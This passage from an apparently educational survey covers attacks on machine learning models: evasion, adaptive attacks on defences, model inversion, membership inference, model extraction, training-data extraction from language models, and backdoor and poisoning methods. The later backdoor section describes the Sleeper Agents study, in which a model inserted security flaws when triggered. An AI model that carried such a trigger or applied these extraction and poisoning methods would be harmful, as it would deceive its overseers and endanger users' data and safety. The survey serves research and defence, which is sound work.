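The first target was a digit classifier that the company MetaMind had trained automatically on data the researchers uploaded. The classifier was about 95% accurate, and the researchers could see only its labels. To train the substitute, they started with 100 digits drawn on a laptop trackpad and ended with 6,400 images. The substitute classified only 67% of ordinary test digits correctly, yet MetaMind's classifier mislabeled 79% of the adversarial examples made with it. The rate was 84% when the researchers started with 150 standard test images. These attacks changed pixels by up to 0.3, which was easy to see but left the digits readable.

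The researchers also fooled models hosted by Amazon and Google, with success rates of 96% and 89%, using a method that needed only 800 queries. They had created all three target models on their own accounts, so the tests did not involve classifiers the companies used in their own products. Graham-Cumming's attack on POPFile, which also used a second filter, had needed 10,000 messages.

### From an attacker's cost to a distance

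As deep learning researchers took over the study of evasion, the vocabulary shifted from "evasion", which describes what an attacker does, to "adversarial example", which describes an input. Many papers used the new term only for inputs very close to an ordinary one. Carlini and Wagner (2016) point out in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* that a noise that a phone interprets as a command is, strictly speaking, not an adversarial example, because it does not resemble an original recording. By this definition, a spam message written from scratch to get past a filter would not be one either.

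The attacker's cost became a norm, a mathematical measure of the size of a change. Lowd and Meek had given each feature its own cost, since some changes hurt a spammer more than others. The norms that image researchers use treat all pixels alike. Carlini and Wagner describe three, which can rank the same two changes differently:

| Norm | What it measures | 10 pixels changed by 0.5 | 784 pixels changed by 0.1 |
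|---|---|---|---|
| L₀ | Number of pixels changed | 10 | 784 |
| L₂ | Straight-line distance (square root of the sum of squared changes) | 1.58 | 2.8 |
| L∞ | Largest change to any pixel | 0.5 | 0.1 |

The first change is smaller when measured by L₀ or L₂, and the second is smaller when measured by L∞. A norm-bounded attack may use any change up to a fixed limit, often written ε. The limit is meant to keep changes hard to see, but Carlini and Wagner acknowledge that no norm matches human perception perfectly. The limit also has a different purpose from the older costs. Dalvi and colleagues' spammer weighed the cost of a disguise against the profit from getting through, while ε is a rule the researcher sets for the test.

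"Targeted" gained its newer meaning, aimed at a chosen output, because image classifiers have many classes. A spam filter can misclassify a spam message in only one way, but a classifier with 1,000 classes can misclassify an image in 999 ways, and researchers needed a word for attacks that aim for a specific wrong class.

### Adaptive attacks on published defences

Many researchers tested their defences only against existing attacks, not against adaptive attacks, which are designed for a particular defence by someone who knows how it works. One defence, defensive distillation, trains a second network to reproduce the class probabilities given by a first network, in the hope of removing blind spots. It had reduced the success rate of earlier attacks from 95% to 0.5%. In 2016, Carlini and Wagner designed three stronger attacks, one for each norm, and all three succeeded against it every time.

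Other researchers tried to detect adversarial examples and reject them. In 2017, Carlini and Wagner tested ten such methods and got past all of them. Six were much less effective than claimed even when the attacker did not know a detector was in use. Against attackers who knew about the detector, five methods gave no extra protection, three gave a little, and two helped only on simple images.

One of the ten defences Carlini and Wagner tested was a digit classifier trained with an eleventh class for adversarial examples. It caught 98.5% of attacks made without knowledge of the defence. They then ran the same attack directly on the defended network, aiming for one of the ten digit classes. The attack always succeeded, with changes to the images only 10% larger than those needed against an undefended network.

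Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, examined nine defences accepted at a leading machine learning conference that year. Seven depended on obfuscated gradients, meaning that they made it hard to calculate a useful gradient without removing the errors themselves. The attackers responded to each form of obfuscation:

| How the defence hides the gradient | The attackers' response |
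|---|---|
| It processes the image in a way that has no usable gradient | Run the defence normally, but use a smooth approximation of it when calculating the gradient |
| It makes random changes to the image or network | Average the gradient over many random changes |
| It passes the image through a very long chain of calculations | Rewrite the problem so that the gradient avoids the chain |

The attacks broke six of the seven defences completely and one partly. When each defence was used alone, the network's accuracy under attack was 0% with four of them, less than 10% with two, and 55% with one.

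The most successful of the nine was a stronger form of adversarial training by Madry and colleagues. It searches for the most harmful permitted change to each training image and adjusts the weights to withstand it:

minimise over θ: average of [maximum of J(θ, x + δ, y) over all δ with ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε]

In 2018, a network trained with Madry and colleagues' method correctly classified 47% of small colour photographs of ten kinds of object when an attacker could change each colour value by up to 0.031 on a scale from 0 to 1, or about 8 of 256 brightness levels. An ordinary network correctly classified about 95% of unaltered photographs. The method was difficult to use with larger images. Training against changes limited by the L∞ norm, which measures the largest change to any single value, also gave little protection against changes limited by other norms.

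Athalye and colleagues listed five signs of obfuscated gradients. One is that a black-box attack works better than a white-box attack, which should not happen because the white-box attacker can do everything the black-box attacker can. Others began to treat the absence of these signs as proof that a defence was sound. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022), in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, warned that the list misses some cases, especially among defences that add random noise.

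Adaptive tests are still hard for defences to pass. *The Attacker Moves Second* found this for language model defences, including some against jailbreaks, which resemble evasion. Theorists are still studying why small changes to an image cause classifiers to make errors, for example in *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026).

### Do real attackers need small changes?

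Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, argued that most of these defences addressed an attack nobody had reason to make. They define an adversarial example more broadly, as any input that an attacker designs to cause a mistake, and divide attackers by what they are free to submit:

| Permitted input | Example |
|---|---|
| A given input with changes that nobody can detect | No convincing example found |
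| A given input with any change that preserves its content | Streaming a boxing match past a copyright detector |
| Anything that does not arouse suspicion | A disguise that fools a face recognition camera while guards are watching |
| Anything with the required content | Spam or malware |
| Anything at all | Unlocking a stolen phone that uses face recognition |

More than fifty papers on defences assumed that the attacker starts with a random image and can change it only within a limit set by a norm. This is closest to the first row, but Gilmer and colleagues could not find a real system where an attacker would need to make such subtle changes. People who stream a boxing match illegally can crop the picture to evade detection, since their viewers won't mind. A popular example in the literature was a stop sign altered to fool a self-driving car, but an attacker could knock the sign over instead.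 Norms are also a poor measure of what people notice. Moving an image sideways by one pixel is barely visible, but for most images it is a large change by any of the usual norms.

Gilmer and colleagues tested Madry and colleagues' defence for handwritten digits, which nobody had broken while keeping changes to the image within the limit it was designed for. When they changed only the background and left the digit readable, the network got every image wrong. Drawing a random line across the image also fooled the network, typically after about six attempts. Both attacks went beyond the defence's limit, but a real attacker would not be bound by it.

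They also described the "test set attack", in which the attacker submits unaltered images until the classifier gets one wrong. Many defences made networks less accurate on ordinary images, and so made this attack easier.

Goodfellow, one of the co-authors, disagreed with part of this argument. He thought that the number of possible errors matters less than how easily an attacker can find them, repeat them and transfer them to other models. The fast gradient sign method produces only a tiny share of possible images, yet it finds an error nearly every time on most undefended networks. He also defended work on small changes as basic research that could help security later. He and his co-authors had intended norm-bounded attacks as an easily measured toy problem and hoped that solutions would carry over to other problems, but by 2018 the best ones had not.

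Small changes are still useful for worst-case tests. A network that fails against an attacker limited to tiny changes will also fail if that attacker is allowed larger ones, but withstanding tiny changes does not rule out failure under larger ones. Norm-bounded tests are therefore better for exposing a weak classifier than for showing that a classifier is safe.

The value of a defence that reduces accuracy on ordinary inputs also depends on how often attacks occur. Gilmer and colleagues reproduce a comparison in which a defended network did better overall than an undefended one only if at least 7.1% of inputs were attacks of the kind tested.

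## Attacks on the secrecy of data and models

Even when a model answers correctly, an attacker can use its answers to learn something about the training data or to copy the model. Huang and colleagues had classified privacy violations separately in 2011, but illustrated them with an attack on a database. From 2013, researchers demonstrated such attacks on trained models.

In *Hacking Smart Machines with Smarter Ones* (2013), Ateniese, Felici and colleagues inferred general facts about a classifier's training data, such as whether it included people of a particular race. Their attacker collects many data sets, some with the property and some without, and trains a classifier on each. The attacker then trains a meta-classifier to tell the two groups of classifiers apart and applies it to the target. Researchers now call this property inference. It could expose a competitor's trade secrets without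 identifying anyone. But the attacker has to see inside the target model and must train the other classifiers with the same technique.

### Guessing a gene from a drug dose

Model inversion works backwards from a model's output to an input the attacker does not know. *Privacy in Pharmacogenetics* (Fredrikson, Lantz and colleagues, 2014) introduced the term in a study of warfarin, a drug that prevents blood clots. The right dose can differ tenfold between patients. Too little can lead to a stroke and too much to uncontrolled bleeding. Two genes, VKORC1 and CYP2C9, affect the dose, so researchers had built models that calculate it from a patient's genes, age, height and other details. They often kept the patients' records private but published the models.

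The attacker has the model and knows the patient's dose, some background such as age and weight, and how common each value is among patients in general. The attack has four steps:

1. Complete the patient's record with each possible variant of the gene, and with every combination of any other missing values.
2. Run each completed record through the model to get a predicted dose.
3. Give each record a weight, which is higher if the predicted dose is close to the real one and if the values in the record are common.
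4. Add up the weights for each variant and choose the variant with the highest total.

The weight of a completed record x is:

weight(x) = π(y, f(x)) × p₁(x₁) × p₂(x₂) × … × p_d(x_d)

Here y is the patient's real dose and f(x) is the predicted one. π is the probability that the real dose is y when the model predicts f(x), and pᵢ(xᵢ) is the share of patients with value xᵢ.

In an invented example, a patient takes 24 mg a week, the gene is the only missing value, and the model's errors have a standard deviation of 8 mg:

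| Variant | Share of patients | Predicted dose | Fit with real dose (1 = perfect) | Weight | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| G/G | 36% | 42 mg | 0.08 | 0.03 | 5% |
| A/G | 34% | 32 mg | 0.61 | 0.21 | 39% |
| A/A | 30% | 22 mg | 0.97 | 0.29 | 55% |

The attacker guesses A/A, although it is the rarest variant.

Fredrikson and colleagues tested the attack on a model trained on 2,644 patients. It predicted the VKORC1 variant correctly up to 58% of the time, compared with 36% for always choosing the most common variant. A model trained specifically to predict the gene did only about five percentage points better. Inversion can only exploit a connection that the model has learned, and for CYP2C9 the attack was no more accurate than always choosing the most common variant, which was right 75% of the time.

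The researchers also tested differential privacy, in which a smaller ε gives stronger protection. When ε was 1 or below, the attack lost most of its advantage. But in simulated clinical trials, models with ε at 5 or below increased the risk of death and other serious harm by up to 26%, compared with starting every patient on the same dose. No setting they tested both protected the genetic information and dosed patients safely.

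### Reconstructing a face from a name

In 2015, Fredrikson, Jha and Ristenpart used a gradient to reconstruct faces from face recognition models in *Model Inversion Attacks that Exploit Confidence Information and Basic Countermeasures*. Each photograph had 10,304 pixels, too many to try every possible value. They trained the models on seven photographs of each of 40 people. Given an image, a model returned a probability for each person. The attacker starts with a blank image, calculates how each pixel affects the victim's probability, changes the pixels to raise it, and repeats. The calculation is much the same as for adversarial examples, but this attacker starts without a photograph and wants to see what the victim looks like.

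The researchers showed the reconstructions to online workers along with five photographs and asked them to pick out the person or say that the person was absent. For the simplest model, the workers were right 75% of the time overall. When the person was among the five, they made the correct choice up to 87% of the time. Reconstructions from two more complex networks were blurrier.

With full access to the simplest model, an attacker could reconstruct a face in 1.4 seconds. An attacker who could see only the scores would have needed 50 to 80 days to reconstruct each face from the complex networks. Rounding the scores to the nearest 0.05 made the faces unrecognisable, but the researchers did not test an attack adapted to rounding. Adler had found a way around rounded match scores in 2004, so this defence may be weaker than it looked.

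In 2020, *The Secret Revealer* noted that inversion had worked convincingly only on simple models, and presented an attack that succeeded against deep networks. The attack guided its search with a generative model, a program that produces realistic images. This makes the results harder to interpret, because some of the detail in a convincing face may come from the generative model and not from the victim's photographs.

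### Facts about a population

Shokri, Stronati and colleagues (2016), in *Membership Inference Attacks Against Machine Learning Models*, drew on a blog post by the computer scientist Frank McSherry to argue that model inversion is not necessarily a breach of privacy. If a gene affects the dose of a drug, that is a scientific fact about all patients, and anyone who knows it can guess at a stranger's genes from the dose they take. A patient who withholds their record gains no protection, because the model will learn the same fact from other people. Only a model that has not learned the connection would prevent such guesses, and it would be useless for dosing.

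The warfarin results mostly support this. The attack was only about 3% more accurate for patients in the training data than for others. The faces were recognisable because each class contained photographs of just one person, so an average of the class looked like that person. When Shokri and colleagues inverted a network that sorts pictures into ten classes, such as trucks and birds, they got blurs that resembled no particular training image.

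But the objection does not cover another result by Fredrikson, Jha and Ristenpart. They attacked two decision trees, hosted by the company BigML, that predicted people's answers to lifestyle surveys. The published trees included the number of respondents who had followed each path, and an attacker could use these counts to infer sensitive answers, such as whether a person had admitted to cheating on a partner. The attack never wrongly inferred such an admission for people known to be in the training data but was much less reliable for others, so taking part in the survey had put respondents at greater risk.

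The objection is also more about who is responsible than about who is harmed. A patient whose genes become known is no better off if the attacker inferred them from a general fact. *A Methodology for Modeling Model Inversion Attacks* raised a question that is easier to test, namely how much more an attacker learns with access to the model than without it.

### Was this record in the training data?

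Shokri and colleagues avoided the problem by asking only whether a particular record was in the training data, a task called membership inference. The answer can be sensitive even if the attacker already has the whole record. For example, if a hospital trained a model only on patients with a certain disease, learning that a person's record was in the training data reveals that the person has the disease.

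The attack is possible because models often behave differently on records they have already seen, typically by giving more confident answers. To learn what this difference looks like, the attacker trains shadow models, which imitate the target but have training data that the attacker knows:

1. Collect or create records similar to the target's training data.
2. Train several shadow models on parts of this data, using the same method or commercial service as the target.
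3. Give each shadow model its own training records and label its answers "in". Then give it an equal number of new records and label those answers "out".
4. Train an attack model to tell the two kinds of answer apart.
5. Submit the record in question to the target, and let the attack model classify the answer as "in" or "out".

The researchers used Google's and Amazon's services to train models that sorted shoppers into 100 types by their purchases. Each model learned from 10,000 records. They tested the attack on equal numbers of members and non-members, so guessing would be right half the time. In the median class, 94% of the records that the attack labelled as members of Google's training data were members. For Amazon's default settings, the figure was 74%. The attack also found nearly all the members. An attacker with no similar data could create some by repeatedly altering random records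 until the target classified them confidently, which took 156 queries per record. When the attack on Google's model used this created data, about 90% of the records it labelled as members were still members, but it found only about half of the members.

These figures depend on the equal split between members and non-members. If only one in 100 candidates were a member, an attack with the same error rates as the one on Google's model would be right about 14% of the people it labelled as members. It would therefore be poor at finding a hospital's patients among a whole city's residents, but could still be informative about someone already suspected of being a patient.

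Shokri and colleagues linked the leak to overfitting, which means that a model does much better on its training data than on new data. They compared several models trained by Google:

| Task | Accuracy on training data | Accuracy on new data | Share of "in" answers that were right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income, 2 classes | 85% | 84% | 50% |
| Purchases, 2 classes | 100% | 98% | 51% |
| Purchases, 10 classes | 100% | 87% | 55% |
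| Purchases, 50 classes | 100% | 69% | 86% |
| Purchases, 100 classes | 100% | 66% | 94% |
| Places visited, 30 classes | 100% | 67% | 68% |
| Hospital stays, 100 classes | 67% | 52% | 66% |

The attack failed where there was almost no overfitting, but overfitting was not the only factor. The model of places visited leaked much less than the one with 50 types of shopper, though the two were about equally overfitted. Models with more classes tended to leak more, partly because each answer contains more numbers for the attacker to analyse.

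Restricting the network's output weakened the attack but did not stop it. The attack was 92% accurate against a neural network trained on the purchase data. Rounding the probabilities to one decimal place reduced this to 89%, and returning only the name of the class reduced it to 66%. Class names alone still leaked some information because the network made different mistakes on new records than on its training records. Regularisation, a training method that discourages large weights, reduced the attack's accuracy to 77% and improved the network's accuracy on new data from 66% to 72%. Stronger regularisation stopped the attack almost completely but reduced the network's accuracy to 63%.

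Later attacks were simpler or assumed less about the target. *Privacy Risk in Machine Learning* (2017) reported that a simple threshold test, which guesses that a record is a member if the model's error on it is small enough, came surprisingly close to the accuracy of shadow models. *ML-Leaks* (2018) used a single shadow model and then showed that the attacker does not need to know how the target is built.

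### Copying a model by asking it questions

In model extraction, the attacker tries to copy the secret model itself. *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs* (Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues, 2016) studied companies that trained models for customers and answered queries for a fee. An attacker might want a copy to avoid paying for queries, to look for private data in it, or to practise evading the original.

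Their simplest target was logistic regression, which adds up weighted features and converts the total into a probability:

f(x) = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·x + β))

Here w contains one weight for each of the d features, and β is a constant called the bias. If the service returns the probability, the attacker can reverse the conversion:

ln [f(x) / (1 − f(x))] = w·x + β

Each query therefore gives one linear equation. There are d + 1 unknowns, so d + 1 suitable queries are enough. Take an invented model with two features that estimates the chance that a customer will renew a subscription:

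| Query | Probability returned | ln [f / (1 − f)] | What the attacker learns |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 26.9% | −1.0 | β = −1 |
| (1, 0) | 73.1% | 1.0 | w₁ = 1 − (−1) = 2 |
| (0, 1) | 18.2% | −1.5 | w₂ = −1.5 − (−1) = −0.5 |

After three queries, the attacker can calculate any answer without paying. For (1, 1), the total is 2 − 0.5 − 1 = 0.5, which gives a probability of 62.2%. Any other three queries would also work unless one of the equations follows from the other two, as the equation for (0.5, 0) follows from those for (0, 0) and (1, 0).

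Tramèr and colleagues needed 41 queries on average, and 113 at most, to copy models trained on real data sets with two classes. These queries would have cost less than ten cents at Google's minimum price. The number needed did not depend on how much data the owner had used for training. Copying a small neural network with 2,225 parameters took 11,125 queries, and the copy gave the same output as the original on more than 99.9% of test inputs.

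Decision trees have no equation to solve. However, each end point of a tree tends to return its own confidence value, which the attacker can use as a label for it. By changing one feature at a time and watching for a new value, the attacker can find every branch. The researchers tested both methods on commercial services, using models they had trained in their own accounts:

| Service | Type of model | Data | Queries | Time |
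|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | Logistic regression | Handwritten digits | 650 | 70 seconds |
| Amazon | Logistic regression | Census records | 1,485 | 2.5 minutes |
| BigML | Decision tree | Credit applications | 1,150 | 10.5 minutes |
| BigML | Decision tree | Survey about steak | 4,013 | 35 minutes |

Every copy matched the original on all tested inputs. The two attacks on Amazon cost 7 and 15 cents.

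Returning only the predicted class is an obvious defence that makes copying slower but still practical. The attacker can use Lowd and Meek's method of searching for the boundary between two classes. Copying the logistic regression models this way took about 2,050 queries on average, 50 times as many as with probabilities. A less exact method needed 827 queries for a copy that agreed with the original more than 99% of the time.

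An attacker can also extract a model to prepare for other attacks. Reconstructing all 40 faces by querying the 2015 model directly would have taken about 800,000 queries. Tramèr and colleagues first made a close copy of the model with 41,216 queries, then used the copy to reconstruct the faces on their own computer. These faces looked the same as those reconstructed from the original model.

### Where the taxonomies put these attacks

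*SoK* (Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues, 2016) placed the new attacks in a general scheme. "SoK" stands for "systematization of knowledge", a type of survey, and the final version appeared at a security conference in 2018. The survey divided attacks by phase, either training or inference (the use of a trained model), and by the property they violate. Integrity and availability concern the model's outputs, while confidentiality and privacy concern the model and its training data. Exposing a company's secret parameters violates confidentiality, and exposing a patient's record violates privacy.

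Unlike the Berkeley taxonomy, the scheme gives different kinds of secret their own columns:

| What the attacker wants | Attacker who can see inside the model | Attacker who can only query it |
|---|---|---|
| Membership | – | Shokri and colleagues |
| Training data | Ateniese and colleagues | Fredrikson and colleagues (warfarin) |
| The model | – | Tramèr and colleagues |

These categories suit privacy attacks better than the Berkeley taxonomy's third axis, which depended on errors. But the column called "training data extraction" is broader than its name. Ateniese and colleagues' attack reveals a statistic about the training data, and the warfarin attack infers a missing attribute of a person who may never have been in the data. Papernot and colleagues questioned whether the attacker in the warfarin study learned the gene from the model or from the patient's known dose, and noted that the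 reconstructed faces were averages.

The scheme also has no privacy attacks in the training phase. Papernot and colleagues considered the secrecy of data during training a traditional access control problem. The scheme therefore omits Huang and colleagues' causative privacy attack, which begins in the training phase and ends with queries to the finished model, so it doesn't fit neatly into either phase.

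### Language models

"Training data extraction" has since taken on a more literal meaning with language models. In *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models* (2020), Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues had OpenAI's GPT-2 generate a large amount of text. They used a form of membership inference to pick out passages that the model predicted suspiciously well, and checked whether these came from its training data. Many did, including names, telephone numbers and email addresses, some of which appeared in only one training document. McSherry's objection does not apply here, because a private telephone number is not a fact about a population.

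Training a model to act as an assistant does not remove what it has memorised. In 2023, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues found an unusual type of request that made ChatGPT stop responding conversationally and output passages of its training text. In *Extracting Books from Production Language Models* (2026), Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues recovered long passages of copyrighted books from commercial models, in some cases nearly a whole novel.

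It is less clear whether membership inference works on language models. Duan, Suri and colleagues (2024), in *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?*, found that existing attacks barely did better than guessing in most cases. Language models are trained on enormous collections of text, usually with only a few passes over each passage, so they overfit less than Shokri and colleagues' small classifiers. A text outside the training data may also share so many phrases with one inside it that it is hard to say what counts as a member. In some earlier successes, the non-members were newer than the members, so an attack could do well just by recognising recent topics.

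Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) used a method similar to shadow models, training many language models for comparison. Their attack did clearly better than chance, but only modestly. This is consistent with the extraction results, because someone extracting data needs only a few strongly memorised passages. Membership inference has to work on any text the attacker chooses, and a model may have learned from that text without memorising it.

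Model extraction has developed in two directions. In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024), Carlini, Paleka and colleagues used algebra, as Tramèr and colleagues had, to recover the exact weights of only one layer of two OpenAI models. Companies seem to worry more about distillation, training a new model on another model's answers. In February 2026, Anthropic accused the Chinese AI companies DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of using thousands of fraudulent accounts to collect millions of answers from its Claude models for this purpose. Distillation copies abilities without recovering any weights. Withholding probabilities, the obvious defence in 2016, does not stop someone who only wants the text. Individual queries can also look like those of an ordinary customer, so a provider has to look for suspicious patterns across many accounts.

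## Backdoors and trojans

A backdoor, or trojan, is hidden behaviour that an attacker plants in a model and that appears only when an input contains a chosen trigger, such as a sticker or an unusual phrase. The model works normally on other inputs. An ordinary accuracy test does not reveal the backdoor because the test data do not contain the trigger. A backdoor is therefore much harder to notice than an attack that poisons a spam filter with dictionary messages, since the filter's owners would soon see that it was blocking their mail.

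### A dishonest supplier

By 2017, training a large image network could take weeks on many processors, so users often paid a cloud service to do it or downloaded a finished network. Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017), in *BadNets*, considered what a dishonest supplier could do. In their threat model, the user specifies the network's design and the supplier returns the trained weights, θ. The user accepts the network, f, if its accuracy on private test data reaches a required level, a*. The attacker wants weights that meet two conditions:

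accuracy of f(x; θ) on clean test data ≥ a*

f(x; θ) = the attacker's label, for every x that contains the trigger

The attacker cannot add a separate trigger detector, because the user has fixed the network's design. Gu and colleagues instead copied some of the training images, added a trigger to the copies, changed their labels and trained the network on the originals and copies together. For handwritten digits, a trigger of one bright pixel in the corner was enough. The network misclassified 0.48% of ordinary digits, compared with 0.50% for a clean network, but assigned the attackers' chosen wrong label to over 99% of digits with the bright pixel.

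They then trained networks to recognise American stop signs, speed-limit signs and warning signs. The triggers were three stickers about the size of a Post-it note, and the attackers wanted stop signs with a sticker to count as speed-limit signs:

| Trigger | Average accuracy on clean signs | Stop signs with the trigger read as speed limits |
|---|---|---|
| None (clean network) | 90.0% | – |
| Yellow square | 89.3% | 90.3% |
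| Bomb | 87.1% | 94.2% |
| Flower | 90.2% | 93.7% |

In the network with the bomb trigger, accuracy on clean speed-limit signs fell from 88.3% to 76.3%, a drop not visible in the averages. A user who checked each class separately might have noticed it. The researchers also stuck a yellow Post-it note on a real stop sign near their office and photographed it. The network classified the sign as a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence.

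The backdoor partly survived transfer learning, in which a user adapts an existing network to a new task. Gu and colleagues kept the early layers of a backdoored network for American signs and retrained the last three on clean Swedish signs. The new network classified 74.9% of clean signs correctly, compared with 72.7% for a network adapted from a clean one. With the trigger present, its accuracy fell to 61.6%, while the other network's fell to 70.2%. The attackers could strengthen the effect by finding the neurons that responded only to the trigger and multiplying their input weights by 20 before releasing the American network. This reduced accuracy to 45.1% with the trigger, but also to 68.3% on clean signs.

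### A few added photographs

An attacker who controls the whole training process is unusually powerful. *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2017) assumes a much weaker attacker, who can add a few labelled examples to the training data but knows neither the network nor the rest of the data. Such an attacker could be a dishonest member of a data-collection team.

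"Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning" (2017) tested attacks on a face recognition system trained on about 600,000 images of 1,283 people. The simplest attack added five noisy copies of one person's photograph to the training data and labelled them as somebody else. In all ten trials, the network then misidentified the photograph and every new noisy copy of it as that other person. The attacked networks' accuracy on ordinary images was between 97.50% and 97.85%, compared with 97.83% for a network trained without the added copies.

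Glasses are a more useful trigger, because anyone can wear them. After training on 57 added images of people with purple sunglasses, the network identified about 90% of faces with those glasses as the target person. Other triggers needed more images. When the researchers made the glasses in the training images faint enough to escape notice, 57 images were still enough for purple sunglasses, but large black-framed glasses worked only 7% of the time. With 577 images, every pair they tested worked over 90% of the time. Two of five volunteers wearing real sunglasses could fool the system every time after it had trained on 40 poisoned images, while the other three still failed sometimes after 200.

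The 57 added images made up roughly a tenth of the training images for a typical target, because the system had fewer than 500 images per person on average. Their share of the whole collection, less than 0.01%, therefore understates their influence.

### Changing a finished model

An attacker can also plant a backdoor after training has ended. Liu, Ma and colleagues (2017), in *Trojaning Attack on Neural Networks*, which appeared at a security conference in 2018, assumed an attacker who downloads a published model, alters it and publishes it again. The attacker has no access to the original training data. The attack works as follows:

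1. Choose the shape and position of the trigger, such as a small logo in one corner, and find a neuron inside the network that responds strongly to changes in that area.
2. Adjust the trigger's pixels to make this neuron's output as large as possible.
3. Make a substitute for the training data by reconstructing an input that the network confidently assigns to each class, as in model inversion.
4. Retrain the later layers on each reconstructed input twice, once with its own label and once with the trigger and the attacker's label.

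The attacker therefore computes the trigger from the model. When the researchers tried an arbitrary logo as the trigger, it affected many neurons slightly but none strongly, and the retrained model did worse on ordinary inputs.

Liu and colleagues tested the attack on four classifiers:

| Task | Loss of accuracy on clean inputs (percentage points) | Success with the trigger on the original data |
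|---|---|---|
| Recognising faces | 2.6 | 95.5% |
| Recognising spoken numbers | 3.0 | 100% |
| Estimating age from a photograph | 0.2 | 100% |
| Judging whether a sentence is positive | 3.5 | 90.8% |

They also made a simulated self-driving car leave the road when it passed a particular sign. All the attacks ran on a laptop. Attacking the face recognition model took about three and a half days, mostly to reconstruct the inputs, and attacking the smallest models took less than two hours.

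Researchers already used the word "trojan" for such attacks. *Neural Trojans* (Liu, Xie and Srivastava, 2017) described the same danger from companies that sell trained networks. *Hardware Trojan Attacks on Neural Networks* (2018) cites a 2013 article by Geigel called "Neural network trojan".

### Poisoning with correct labels

Anyone who checks the training data for the traffic-sign attack can see that some stop signs are mislabelled. Clean-label poisoning avoids this by using examples whose labels look right. Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Poison Frogs! Targeted Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks*, made a network misclassify one chosen image without reducing its overall accuracy. They subtly altered a correctly labelled image so that the network's internal features for it resembled those of the chosen image. One poisoned image was enough when the user retrained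 only part of an existing network, but training all the layers required about 50. *MetaPoison* (2020) extended clean-label poisoning to deep networks trained from scratch.

The attack in *Poison Frogs!* has no trigger, because the attacker chooses the image in advance and does not alter it. Turner, Tsipras and Mądry (2019), in *Label-Consistent Backdoor Attacks*, combined correct labels with a trigger. They made images of the target class harder to recognise, though still plausible to a person, and added the trigger to them. The network then learned to rely on the trigger because it was easier to recognise than the object. Whether an attack uses a trigger and whether it uses wrong labels are therefore separate questions:

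| | Trigger | No trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong labels | Gu and colleagues; Chen and colleagues | Biggio and colleagues' poisoned digits of 2012 |
| Correct labels | Turner and colleagues | Shafahi and colleagues |

Correct labels were not new in themselves, since the worms that misled Polygraph and the dictionary messages that poisoned SpamBayes had them too.

### Where taxonomies put backdoors

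In the Berkeley taxonomy, a backdoor is closest to a causative integrity attack. The attacker has to act during both training and use, first to implant the backdoor and then to activate it with a trigger such as a sticker. The Berkeley group's causative game allows for both steps. But its definition of "causative" requires influence over the training data, so it excludes an attacker who only alters a published model.

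The specificity axis also fits backdoors poorly. The trigger can work on almost any input, which suggests an indiscriminate attack, but the attacker can use it on just one stop sign. The attack is usually targeted in the deep-learning sense of the word.

*Wild Patterns* classifies backdoors as integrity poisoning through training data, which leaves out tampering with the model itself. Microsoft's 2019 list has separate entries for poisoning, backdoors and supply chain attacks. Separate entries are easier to find in a checklist, but these three overlap, and the traffic-sign attack could belong under all of them.

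*Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) divides backdoors by how the attacker inserts them: through the training data, by changing the weights directly, or through the network's design, for example with a malicious component in one layer. Like the attack points in biometrics, this division helps in choosing defences. Inspecting the training data can expose a mislabelled stop sign, but not weights that an attacker changed afterwards.

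### Searching models for trojans

A buyer who has only the finished model can try to work out what would trigger a backdoor in it. *Neural Cleanse*, an early method for detecting backdoors, reconstructs a possible trigger for each class and compares their sizes. Making a clean network classify any sign as a speed limit sign should take a fairly large change to the image. If a very small change is enough for one class but not for the others, the network may have a backdoor.

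From 2020, IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence services, tested such methods in a programme called TrojAI. Reese and colleagues describe the results in the programme's final report. The testers built 19,264 models, about half of them with trojans, for tasks that included classifying images, answering questions and detecting malware. Research teams submitted detectors, which NIST ran on models the teams had not seen.

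Most detectors used one of two approaches. Weight analysis looks for statistical anomalies in a model's parameters. It is fast but became much less effective on large models. Trigger inversion searches for an input that activates the hidden behaviour, as *Neural Cleanse* does. It takes more computing power but was arguably more successful, especially as models grew.

The testers scored each detector by the probability that it rated a randomly chosen trojaned model as more suspicious than a randomly chosen clean one. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect detection scores 1. In a late round on models that find objects in images, the best detector scored 0.926. In a round on language models, four teams scored 1, but the test set had only 12 models, and their trojans were unusually easy to find. Each trojaned model gave a fixed response to a fixed trigger phrase, and once it had the first word of that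 response, it tended to produce the rest even without the trigger. One winning method, BAIT, therefore tried every first word and looked for continuations that the model predicted with unusually high confidence.

The testers also ran the four detectors that had scored perfectly on language models whose trojans worked less reliably, at most 95% of the time. The worst result was close to guessing. An attacker with many chances to use a trigger might accept a lower success rate to make the trojan harder to find.

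Detectors raised false alarms on clean models because these can learn shortcuts that behave like trojans, such as associating cows with grass. Reese and colleagues call these shortcuts "natural trojans". Detectors also tended to work poorly on types of model they were not designed for. Removing a trojan without harming the model remains unsolved, and no current method can guarantee that a repaired model is clean. Safety training may not remove trojans either. Reese and colleagues describe an experiment called *Sleeper Agents*, in which a language model wrote safe code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and inserted security flaws when it gave 2024. Standard safety training failed to remove this behaviour, and in some cases taught models to recognise their triggers better.

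### Backdoors from 250 documents

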